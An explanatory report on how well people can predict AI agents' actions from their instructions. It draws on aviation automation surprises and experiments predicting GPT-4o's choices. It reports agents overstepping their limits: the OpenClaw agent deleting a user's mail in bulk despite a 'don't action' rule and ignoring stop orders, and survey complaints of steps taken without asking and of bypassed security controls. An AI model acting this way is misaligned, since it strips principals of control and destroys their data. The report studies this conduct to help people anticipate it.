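# Can people predict what their AI agent will do from what they told it?

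## What it means to foresee an agent's actions from an instruction

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails, changing files or buying things. Its principal is the person who gives it a task and on whose behalf it acts. The instruction is everything the principal told the agent before it began, including any standing rules. Most instructions leave many decisions to the agent. A principal's foresight is how closely the forecasts they make before the agent starts match what it does.

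People now delegate in this way on a large scale. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its agent for coding and office work, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task worth eight hours of an experienced person's time rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. They used a language model to estimate task times in a 0.1% sample of accounts. The largest requests tend to open a session, before the principal has seen any of the agent's work in that session. A first message was more than twice as likely as a fourth to ask for over an hour of human work.

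Take an ordinary errand. Someone with several thousand old messages writes "clean up my inbox" and goes to lunch. Before leaving, this principal might want to foresee:

- the result, meaning which messages will still be there afterwards;
- the steps, for instance whether the agent will archive old mail, delete it or sort it into folders;
- side effects, which are changes the task did not call for, such as a new filter that diverts future mail;
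- the cost in time and money;
- whether the agent will stop to ask before it does something hard to undo.

Users complain about all of these. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and extracted 6,623 accounts of agents handling delegated work in ways their users had not expected or wanted. Of these, 11.5% described an agent departing from the expected course or an agreed plan, 9.1% excessive cost, 7.5% work outside the task, and 4.2% a consequential step taken without asking. Another 4.5% described agents that stopped before the job was done. These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs. When 73 experienced users later reported which failures they had encountered, the ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

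A principal can predict the result correctly but still be wrong about the actions. Suppose the person at lunch correctly predicts that about a hundred messages will remain. They expected the agent to archive the rest, but it deleted them and also cancelled a mailing list that carried notices from a child's school. If the forecast were judged only on whether the inbox ended up as predicted, it would be scored as a success. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the event it predicts.

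### How an instruction becomes actions

Current agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) opened OpenAI's series on how Codex works, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) summarises the core of the design, which is a loop. Given the user's input, the model either calls a tool or replies to the user. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model chooses again.

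A one-sentence instruction can lead to a long series of actions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes an agent that is asked to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then repairs a formatting error and tests once more before saving the change. Which lines it edits depends on which tests fail, and the person who typed the request may never have run those tests. Similarly, an agent searching an inbox for old mail may find a folder of receipts that its user had forgotten, and it has to treat them as either clutter or records.

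A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Its probability can be written as a product over its steps:

P(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | c(x, hₜ)) · E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here x is the instruction, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the outcome returned by the mailbox or file system, and hₜ is the record of all earlier actions and outcomes. π gives the model's probability for each action, and E gives the probability of each outcome. The function c gives the text that the harness shows the model. The principal wrote x, but hₜ does not exist yet when the principal makes a forecast, and few principals know much about c.

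That text usually contains more than the principal's own words. It can include the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, and what OpenAI calls skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a kind of task. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of weekly Codex users invoked a skill in June 2026, up from 5.4% at the start of March. Some skills come preinstalled, so a principal who relies on one gives the agent instructions that someone else wrote.

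The text the model reads can also leave out part of what the user told it. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so when the record of a run grows too long, the harness compresses it, which is called compaction. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) described as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. She sent it three messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer it was on.

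OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database, reports that hundreds of emails were lost and describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule. Yue's explanation suggests instead that compaction had removed the original rule from the text the model used to choose its steps. Compaction does not by itself explain why her later orders to stop failed.

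A principal doesn't need to predict every step of a run, which would be hard. If they had a 95% chance of predicting each of twenty steps, and the steps were independent, they would have about a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. Principals mostly care about a few events, such as the agent deleting something before they approve it. The ideal forecast for such an event is the total probability of all the runs in which it happens, however else those runs differ.

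### Trust, satisfaction and noticing errors

Research on delegation measures several things that are easy to mistake for foresight, most often trust. In a survey of 289 US adults across 45 scenarios, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more also wanted it to do more of the task, though many wanted to keep approval or the final decision for themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers rated how independently they let agents work. Some 53% gave agents high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning, and the ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. These numbers measure how much autonomy people give agents rather than how well they can predict what the agents will do. A developer might give the same high rating because the agent's steps are familiar or because a mistake would be easy to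 reverse.

Trusting an agent is different from being able to foresee what it will do. One can trust an accountant without any idea of what the accountant will do on a given morning, and one can predict with near certainty that a bad agent will botch a job. Yue came to trust her agent after weeks of success on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her experience was real evidence about small inboxes but not about compaction, because the test inbox had presumably never been large enough to trigger it.

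Satisfaction is a judgement on what happened, so a principal may be delighted by a lucky outcome they did not foresee. They may also be dissatisfied with an outcome they did foresee, which is why *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students at Virginia Tech, asked whether users were dissatisfied because of errors in the output or because the agent exceeded what they felt they had authorised.

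Spotting an error afterwards is a different skill from foreseeing it. A principal may fail to foresee a deletion but catch it within a minute, or may rightly suspect that an agent will cut corners but never find out where it did. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to rate kinds of failure for seriousness and ease of noticing. Participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across 23 categories. Bypassing a security control and acting without permission were both in the serious, hard-to-notice group. These ratings are opinions from 14 to 17 people per category, and nobody tested whether the raters would in fact have noticed the failures. Still, they give a reason to want foresight, because a principal cannot count on catching afterwards what they failed to predict.

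The same study shows why researchers cannot measure foresight by asking people afterward what they had expected. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the relevant kind when asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read concrete scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each category. Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 81% of the people who rated it, but no one had mentioned it unprompted. People who forget failures are unlikely to remember accurately what they had predicted, so researchers have to record predictions before the run starts.

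"Expecting" an agent to do something can mean thinking that it should or predicting that it will. Mittal and colleagues use the first sense when they define failures as departures from the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. A user can think an agent should ask before deleting something and correctly predict that it won't. Complaints and regrets record what users thought the agent should do, whereas foresight concerns what they predicted it would do.

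### Four sources of a wrong forecast

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), written before agents were in wide use, lists twelve problems in communication between people and agents. It builds on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 description of common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that two speakers build up as they talk. A user has to convey the goal, preferences about how to reach it, and corrections for next time. An agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it caused and whether it reached the goal. The other four problems are general: letting the user verify behaviour, behaving consistently, choosing the right amount of detail, and deciding which past exchanges matter.

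Most of the examples in Bansal and colleagues' paper are invented, so it describes the difficulties but doesn't measure them. In one scenario, which resembles the inbox case, an agent that manages server storage deletes files nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents get permission for costly or irreversible steps. They also warn against telling users everything, since a person who receives dozens of updates will miss the one that matters. They suggest leaving out detail on steps the user already expects and announcing the surprising ones. This advice is sensible, but to follow it a designer must first know what the user expects, which requires some measure of the user's foresight.

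The paper's examples also help to separate four reasons why a forecast fails. The simplest is what researchers call underspecification, where many courses of action would satisfy the same instruction. "Clean up my inbox", for example, permits both archiving and deleting emails. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user gives an agent a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip, and the agent plans a holiday, with scenic layovers and a resort far from the meetings. The user fills the gap in the instruction from their own habits and purposes, while the agent fills it with whatever is likely under its model.

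A forecast can also fail because the principal's mental model is wrong. A mental model is the picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict it. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it plotted simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the component that ran its code had no internet connection. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse would have forecast a chart of the real data, and the error would not be due to a vague request.

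Sometimes an agent departs from an instruction, doing something that conflicts with it even though the instruction is clear and the principal reads it correctly. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the Reddit accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected. The broader category, which also includes broken plans, fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026, perhaps because models had become better at following instructions. A departure can still be predictable. For example, a principal who has seen an agent skip its confirmation step twice can estimate the probability that it will do so again.

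Chance is the remaining source of uncertainty. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different runs. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that proves a theorem directly in one run and checks its proof with separate software in another. They add that runs can still differ with the model's randomness turned off, because a website or mailbox may have changed between them. If an agent deletes mail in three runs out of ten, the best available forecast of deletion is 30%, and a principal who gave that forecast was not wrong if the agent then deletes mail. Judging such forecasts requires many runs and a scoring rule that rewards people for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

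One surprise can have several of these causes. Yue's rule was clear, so the agent departed from it by deleting the mail. Compaction led to the deletions, and someone whose mental model of the agent included compaction could at least have imagined them. Nobody reran the same agent on the same inbox, so it is unknown whether chance played a part. Repeated runs would help settle this, because if an agent deletes mail in every one of twenty runs, chance is not the explanation. If several careful readers disagree about what an instruction allows, the problem is probably its wording.

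Automated systems surprised their operators before language models existed. Aviation researchers call it automation surprise when a system does something its operator did not expect, even though it may be working as designed. Learning about foresight from such a case requires knowing what the person was shown beforehand, what they predicted, what the system did, and how the prediction was compared with the result. In the inbox case, Yue had seen her agent behave well on a small inbox for weeks, and her screenshots record many of its commands. But her prediction has to be inferred from her alarm, and the only comparison is her own account afterwards.

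## Pilots surprised by autopilots that did as they were set

A flight crew instructs an autopilot by choosing modes, which determine what quantity the autopilot controls, and setting target values for it to reach or hold. With a heading mode on and 230 in the heading window, for example, the aircraft turns to a compass heading of 230 degrees and stays on it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this works on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can dial a heading, speed, altitude or vertical speed into a panel and press a button for the matching mode, which suits quick changes near an airport. They can also type a whole route into a computer, with speeds and altitudes for each stage, and have the aircraft follow it. Both the panel and the computer are part of what pilots call the flight management system.

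The same number can mean different things in different modes, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode will probably be wrong about what the aircraft does next. Researchers call this mode confusion. Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. When a 737 reaches its target altitude, the autopilot stops climbing and starts holding that altitude. If the pilot sets a climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that doesn't hold the requested climb rate. To predict what the aircraft will do, a pilot has to know the current mode and what would end it.

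### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The approach chart gave a slope of 5.5%, which the captain correctly converted to an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could follow a descent angle or a vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, both values also appeared in the same window. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", because it gave vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute.

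The vertical speed v that belongs to an angle θ depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground, g. With v in feet per minute and g in knots,

v = 101.3 · g · tan θ

At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 820 feet per minute. The digits 33 could therefore mean a normal approach or a descent four times as fast.

The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet at the right place, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon, and settled at 3,300 feet per minute. About 30 seconds later the captain said they needed to watch the descent. About 15 seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 people. On the planned slope it would have descended only about 600 feet by then.

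The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concludes from the flight recordings that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode throughout the descent. The French investigators could not be certain how this led to the wrong rate, but they rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the captain meant to set an angle and believed the angle mode was on. He had either forgotten to press the button that changes modes or pressed an identical button that switches the altitude display between feet and metres. In the second, he knew he was in vertical-speed mode but dialled in 33 by rote because it was the number from his briefing. The investigators thought an equipment fault "not very probable" but could not rule one out. The FAA account goes further and calls the mode mix-up "highly probable".

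If the captain believed the angle mode was on, he was wrong about the autopilot's state. If he dialled 33 by rote, he may have known which mode was on and entered the number by mistake. Either way, he presumably expected to descend at about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft followed its settings.

The button's design may have contributed, because it changed two things at once, pairing heading with vertical speed and track over the ground with descent angle. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and angle before the final turn. But the controller was giving the crew headings to steer, and the investigators thought the captain might have put off the switch to make these easier to follow. Both pilots were then busy lining up with the runway. They had little experience of the A320, with 162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot, according to the chapter *Facts Established by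 the Investigation*. The aircraft also had no system to warn of approaching ground.

Instructors had often seen the same mix-up in training, where pilots generally caught it quickly. Ministry of Transport and Tourism investigators estimated from reported incidents that such errors went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. Within a month of the accident, the French aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the chapter *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. The window has since been changed to show the faster descent as "-3300".

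### What pilots could predict

Nobody recorded what the crew of Flight 148 expected the aircraft to do, but researchers have surveyed other pilots about being surprised by automation. In Earl Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that there were modes they did not understand. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, later put the same statements to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and asked them to describe actual surprises. The 135 who replied gave similar ratings.

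Their stories show how instructions pilots give the computer early in a flight can cause trouble later. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They complied without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Other pilots had changed their cruising speed on one page of the computer without realising that the descent speed, on another page, would stay as it was. The aircraft then sped up at the start of the descent when they expected it to slow down. Another 28 reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded.

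A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, published in 1994, came closer to measuring foresight. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. Sarter and Woods included situations that earlier pilots had found confusing. During quiet stretches, they asked each pilot what the system would do next, or what the pilot would do if something went wrong, and compared the answers with how the system really worked.

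Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on the following questions.

| Question | Pilots who answered correctly, of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on? | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 |
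| What are all the ways to leave the automatic approach mode? | 3 |
| What happens if you ask for too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode? | 9 |

The takeoff question concerns the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers. Below 64 knots, it pushes the levers to takeoff thrust, and if the pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again. At 64 knots and above, it does not move them. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, and 16 of the 20 pilots left this step out. Three of them realised their mistake when asked directly. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked.

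Some pilots could recite how the autothrottle behaves but did not use that knowledge when they had to stop the aircraft. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Others discovered gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimated their understanding, because pilots in the simulator had more trouble than the survey ratings had suggested. The comparison is loose, since the survey and the simulator study involved different pilots, but it is a reason not to rely on people's own ratings of how well they understand a system.

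These failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult and the participants were volunteers. Pilots also gave single answers without probabilities, so the study doesn't show which mistakes were confident and which were guesses. Still, unlike most accident reports, it includes predictions made before the event and known correct answers to compare them with.

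### How often surprises happen, and why

Sarter, Woods and Billings later devoted a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (1997), to such events. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, summarise the pattern this research found. The system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do.

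In *Automation surprise* (2017), Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how common such events were in everyday flying. They asked about the last time each pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, or about one per hundred flights, since the median pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month. Less than 10% of the reported cases put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of over eight hours.

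That figure is compatible with 16 of 20 pilots getting the takeoff question wrong. Pilots seldom have to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, so a pilot can hold a mistaken belief about the autothrottle for years without being surprised. A survey of surprises also misses wrong expectations that pilots never noticed or have forgotten.

Researchers disagree about why these surprises happen. In Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's model, people come to trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it. Amy Rankin and colleagues instead base their model on sensemaking, the continual effort to fit what one sees to what one expects. In their model, a crew may be watching carefully but misread what they see because they misunderstand the situation, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore.

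De Boer and Dekker argued that the Dutch survey favoured the sensemaking model over the overtrust model for three reasons. First, 59% of the pilots who described a surprise said it had not changed their trust in the system, whereas De Boer and Dekker took the overtrust model to predict a considerable fall. Second, 89% had noticed the problem without help from a colleague or an alarm. Third, the pilots blamed a lack of understanding more often than too much trust.

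None of the three counts is strong. A survey of surprises that pilots remember will naturally turn up surprises they noticed. The third count depends on how one reads the answers. Pilots most often chose "system malfunction" as the cause, in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker counted this as misunderstanding, because aircraft systems seldom break. They may be right, but they did not ask the pilots what they meant. They also reported too much trust as 12%, its share of all 315 causes named. Pilots named it in 38 of 180 events, or 21%, about as often as lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, at 19%. The survey is useful evidence on how often pilots notice surprises, but it does not settle what causes them.

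The dispute matters for foresight because the two models describe different failures. A pilot who stops monitoring the aircraft may still have been able to predict what it would do, while a pilot with a mistaken picture of it would have predicted wrongly even if asked beforehand.

### Comparing the mental model with the machine

If a surprise comes from a mismatch between an operator's mental model and the machine, analysts can look for mismatches before anyone flies. The computer scientist John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, developed ways to do this around 2000. The analyst draws a state diagram of the machine, which shows the states it can be in and the events that move it between them, and a second diagram of what the operator believes. The analyst then feeds the same events to both diagrams and searches for any sequence after which they disagree. A program called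 a model checker can do the search for large diagrams.

The autothrottle makes a small example. The machine has three states:

- Driving, in which it pushes the levers to takeoff thrust and returns them there if the pilot pulls them back;
- Holding, in which the engines are at takeoff thrust but the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them;
- Idle, in which the pilot has pulled the levers back and they have stayed back.

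The pilots who left out the disconnect step seem to have had a simpler diagram in mind. It has only two states, takeoff thrust and idle, and pulling the levers back always leads to idle. Running both diagrams together from the start of the takeoff roll gives three cases.

| Machine's state | Event | Pilot expects | Machine's next state | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Speed reaches 64 knots | Takeoff thrust | Holding | Yes |
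| Holding | Pilot pulls levers back | Idle | Idle | Yes |
| Driving | Pilot pulls levers back | Idle | Driving | No |

The search finds a surprise after a single event, when the pilot pulls the levers back before the plane reaches 64 knots. The pilot's model is right in every other case, so experience might never correct it.

One remedy is to teach pilots the missing state and display it clearly. Another is to have pilots always disconnect the autothrottle before pulling the levers back. They then reach idle from both Driving and Holding, and the two-state model becomes accurate enough. One of the four pilots who answered correctly in the simulator study did so only because he thought disconnecting was standard procedure. He did not know what would happen otherwise, but his takeoff would have stopped as he expected. An operator's model can leave out a lot, as long as it separates the states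 in which the same action by the operator has different results. Degani and Heymann used this idea to work out how simple a model and a display could be and still be correct.

Rushby tried the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, which in some circumstances could cancel the level-off at the target altitude after a pilot adjusted the vertical speed. The model checker found this sequence automatically. But the method can only find mismatches between the diagrams it is given. Rushby suggested basing the operator's diagram on training materials, advice from human-factors experts or simple requirements for consistent behaviour, and any of these may differ from what a particular pilot believes. The method also finds possible surprises without estimating how often they will occur.

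### What carries over to AI agents

An autopilot has a limited number of modes, which its manufacturer documents, and it responds the same way whenever its state and settings are the same. Its operators are professionals who have trained on it and must pass tests. An AI agent's possible actions are open-ended, its behaviour can vary between runs, and most people who instruct one have had no training. Failure rates from cockpits therefore cannot be used as estimates for agents.

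Principals won't necessarily do worse than pilots, though. The A320 would accept 33 in either mode and could not use the captain's briefing to work out which mode he meant. A language model that had read the briefing would very probably have understood the number as an angle. Agents can use context to avoid some of the errors that autopilots make by following settings literally. But they also use context to fill gaps in an instruction, which can lead them to take steps the principal never had in mind.

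State diagrams are still useful for parts of an agent that work like modes. In Summer Yue's inbox case, for instance, the system had two states, one with her rule in the text the model read and one after compaction had removed it. Her mental model seems to have had only the first. With an agent, however, each state gives only a probability of an action. If K means that the rule is still in the text and L that it has been lost, then

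P(deletion) = P(K) · P(deletion | K) + P(L) · P(deletion | L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compaction makes the agent lose the rule in one run out of ten. The agent deletes mail without approval in 2% of runs when it keeps the rule and in 60% when it loses it. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 7.8%. A principal who did not know about compaction might forecast 2%, even after long experience with small inboxes. A hidden state can therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of almost four, even though most runs cause no surprise.

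The findings about people probably apply to AI agents better than the diagrams do. Pilots who handled routine tasks well made poor predictions in unusual situations, and some didn't realize they would. There is little reason to expect untrained principals to do better, so a test of their foresight should include unusual cases and ask for predictions instead of ratings of understanding. Pilots also had trouble with settings they had forgotten, and principals could have much the same trouble with standing rules they wrote months ago and no longer remember.

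The disconnect-first procedure may be the most practical lesson. If a user lets an agent read a mailbox but not change it, and the software enforces that restriction, the user can correctly predict that the agent will delete nothing, however it interprets the instruction.

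## Predicting how an AI will decide for someone

Software can block an agent from deleting mail, but it can't settle choices among permitted options. An agent that books a trip has to weigh price against comfort, and one that handles donations has to pick an amount. The best choice depends on the person, so anyone who delegates such a choice needs to foresee how the agent will make the trade-off. Economists' standard tasks for studying how people make trade-offs can also be used to measure how well people predict an AI that chooses for someone.

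### Three hundred people predict GPT-4o

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report a January 2025 experiment with 300 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, playing for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

- In two betting tasks, they chose how much of their tokens to risk. One gave them 100 tokens and a 35% chance of tripling whatever they bet. The other gave them 200 tokens and a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times the bet. Otherwise they lost what they had bet.
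- In a waiting task, they named the payment in 60 days that would be as good to them as 150 tokens in 30 days.
- In four giving tasks, they decided how many tokens to give to a stranger. Two of these were plain, with 100 and 300 tokens. In the others they had 100 tokens, and the stranger received either double or half of what they gave.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, they and a stranger each chose whether to cooperate, without knowing the other's choice. Each got 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 60 and the other got 90.
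- In a guessing game, everyone picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won 5,000 tokens.

Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user in the same nine tasks and in a new one, deciding how much of 200 tokens to give away. They were not told that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they read the exact instruction it had received. The researchers called the model "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant" and required it to follow the user's instructions strictly. They also told it that the user was busy, needed an answer in exactly the requested format, and might receive tokens depending on that answer. Participants earned 100 tokens, or ten cents, for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average answer.

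The instruction left out how generous, patient or cautious the user was, so GPT-4o had to fill in those details itself. These are the averages for four of the tasks.

| Task | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, of 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 |
| Tokens bet, of 100 | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57.33% | 51.17% | 10.08% |
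| Number picked in the guessing game | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 |

GPT-4o gave away nearly half of the user's tokens, while people gave away just over a quarter of their own. It also bet much less than people and rarely cooperated. In all four tasks, people predicted that it would do roughly what a person would.

To measure this, He and colleagues defined relative prediction accuracy. Let X be people's average choice, P their average prediction and Y the AI's average choice. Then

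relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The score is 1 if the average prediction equals the AI's choice, 0 if it equals the human choice, and 0.5 if it is halfway between them. In the 100-token giving task, the AI's choice was 48.94 tokens, the human choice was 27.27, and the average prediction was 31.68. The two choices were 21.67 tokens apart, and the prediction was 17.26 tokens from the AI's choice, so the score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or 0.20.

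That was the highest of the nine scores. The lowest was 0.08, in the guessing game, and the 95% confidence intervals were all well below 0.5. Some participants may have asked a chatbot for help, since 11% copied text from the page at least once. Excluding the participants who copied text made the scores slightly lower.

Relative prediction accuracy shows which of two answers a prediction is closer to, but not how large the error is. When the stranger received half of each gift, people scored 0.17 and missed by only 9 tokens. In the prisoner's dilemma, they scored 0.13 and missed by 41 percentage points. The score also uses averages, so one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate.

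Individual predictions were often far off. He and colleagues put all the tasks on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated how far each participant missed on average. People who used AI less than two days a week and had no special faith in its decisions missed by about 34 points. Going by the published averages, someone who always answered with the midpoint of the scale would have missed by about 20. The comparison is a little unfair to participants, who were paid for landing close to the right answer but not for making a large error smaller. It still suggests that their beliefs about the AI's choices made their predictions worse.

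### Expecting the AI to share one's own tastes

Participants expected the AI to choose as people do, but each also expected it to choose somewhat as they themselves had. This second error does not show up in the averages. He et al. call the first tendency anthropomorphic projection and the second self-projection.

In the 100-token giving task, someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more. In the other tasks with numerical answers, a difference of ten in people's own answers went with a difference of 3.7 to 4.9 in their predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who had cooperated predicted a cooperation rate for the AI about 15 percentage points higher than people who had not.

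The tenth task could test whether participants were just repeating their own remembered answers, because none of them had made that choice before. People who had been generous in the earlier giving tasks predicted that the AI would be generous too. Their gifts explained much more of the variation in these predictions than their bets did. Participants seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, onto the AI, and not just a number they remembered.

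GPT-4o's answer did not depend on who was predicting it, so if a generous person and a stingy person both expect it to share their tastes, at least one of them is wrong. Still, someone who knows only that a chatbot learned from human writing might reasonably start from their own choice, since it is one example of what people do.

People make the same assumption about each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of an AI's. Self-projection was about as strong, and averaged over the tasks, the effect for AI was 0.87 times the effect for people. But the predictions about people were far more accurate. In the 100-token giving task, this group gave 20.13 tokens on average and predicted 23.93, an error of less than 4 tokens, compared with 17 when participants predicted the AI's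 choice. The groups differed in age and other respects, so the exact difference means little, but predictions about people were more accurate because one's own taste is a better guide to the average person's choices than it was to GPT-4o's.

Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for it, predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than others did, and they projected their own choices onto it about as much. The estimates of projection are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Everyday uses such as drafting emails may not show people how much of a user's money an AI would give to a stranger. The study also couldn't test whether people would learn from watching an AI make these choices, because participants got no feedback until the end.

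### How a better AI can leave its user worse off

Misjudging an AI matters most when it changes what people delegate. In a mathematical model of this by He and colleagues, a user can make a decision by habit, spend time and attention studying it properly, or delegate it to an AI without that effort. The user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone often gets requests from charities and gives each the same amount. The ideal gift varies by charity, and the usual amount typically misses it by $10. Researching each charity would take too long. An AI would miss by $22, but the user underestimates the AI's errors by half and expects it to miss by $11. The user therefore sticks with the usual amount, which is the right decision.

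Now the developer improves the AI so that it misses by $18. The user expects it to miss by $9, which is less than their own error of $10, so they delegate. The actual error rises from $10 to $18, and the squared loss from 100 to 324. The AI has improved at every decision, but its user is worse off. This can't happen to a user who knows how large the AI's errors are, because that user would delegate only once the error fell below $10.

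Self-projection also leads people to delegate too much in this model. If the AI always makes the choice that suits the average person, someone with moderately unusual tastes may still delegate because they believe the AI partly shares those tastes. Someone with slightly more unusual tastes can tell that the AI won't suit them and decides for themselves, so they may end up better off than the first person.

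The experiment measured the errors this model is based on, but it did not test the model's result, because participants only predicted the AI's choices and never decided whether to delegate to it. The result also depends on people deciding whether to delegate by comparing expected losses, which they may not do.

### Other models and newer ones

The low scores come from one model, GPT-4o, asked in one way. By late 2026, that model was several generations old. He et al. also made it answer with a number or a letter without reasoning first. They wrote the instruction themselves, whereas a principal usually writes their own and may know better what it leaves out.

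Because participants did not know which model they were predicting, He and colleagues also gave the tasks to three models besides GPT-4o. With 100 tokens to give away, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. People predicted 32 on average, which was close for GPT-4o-mini (a relative prediction accuracy of 0.94) but far off for both Gemini models. Only 5 of the 27 accuracy scores for these three models were above 0.5, so the original finding of low accuracy was not limited to GPT-4o. But no single prediction could have been right for all four models, so some of the apparent failure to understand AI came from not knowing which model was being predicted.

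Averages also don't show how much an AI's decisions vary between runs, which matters to a principal who relies on a single run. An average gift of 49 tokens could come from an AI that gives about 49 every time, or from one that gives everything in half of its runs and almost nothing in the rest.

Models that reason before they answer choose differently from those that don't, at least in choices involving risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, and compared them with an imaginary player who always takes the option with the highest average payoff. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like this player, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, had correlations below 0.5. Their choices also shifted with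 the order of the options and with whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses. No leading model of either kind closely resembled the human participants, with the highest correlation being 0.42.

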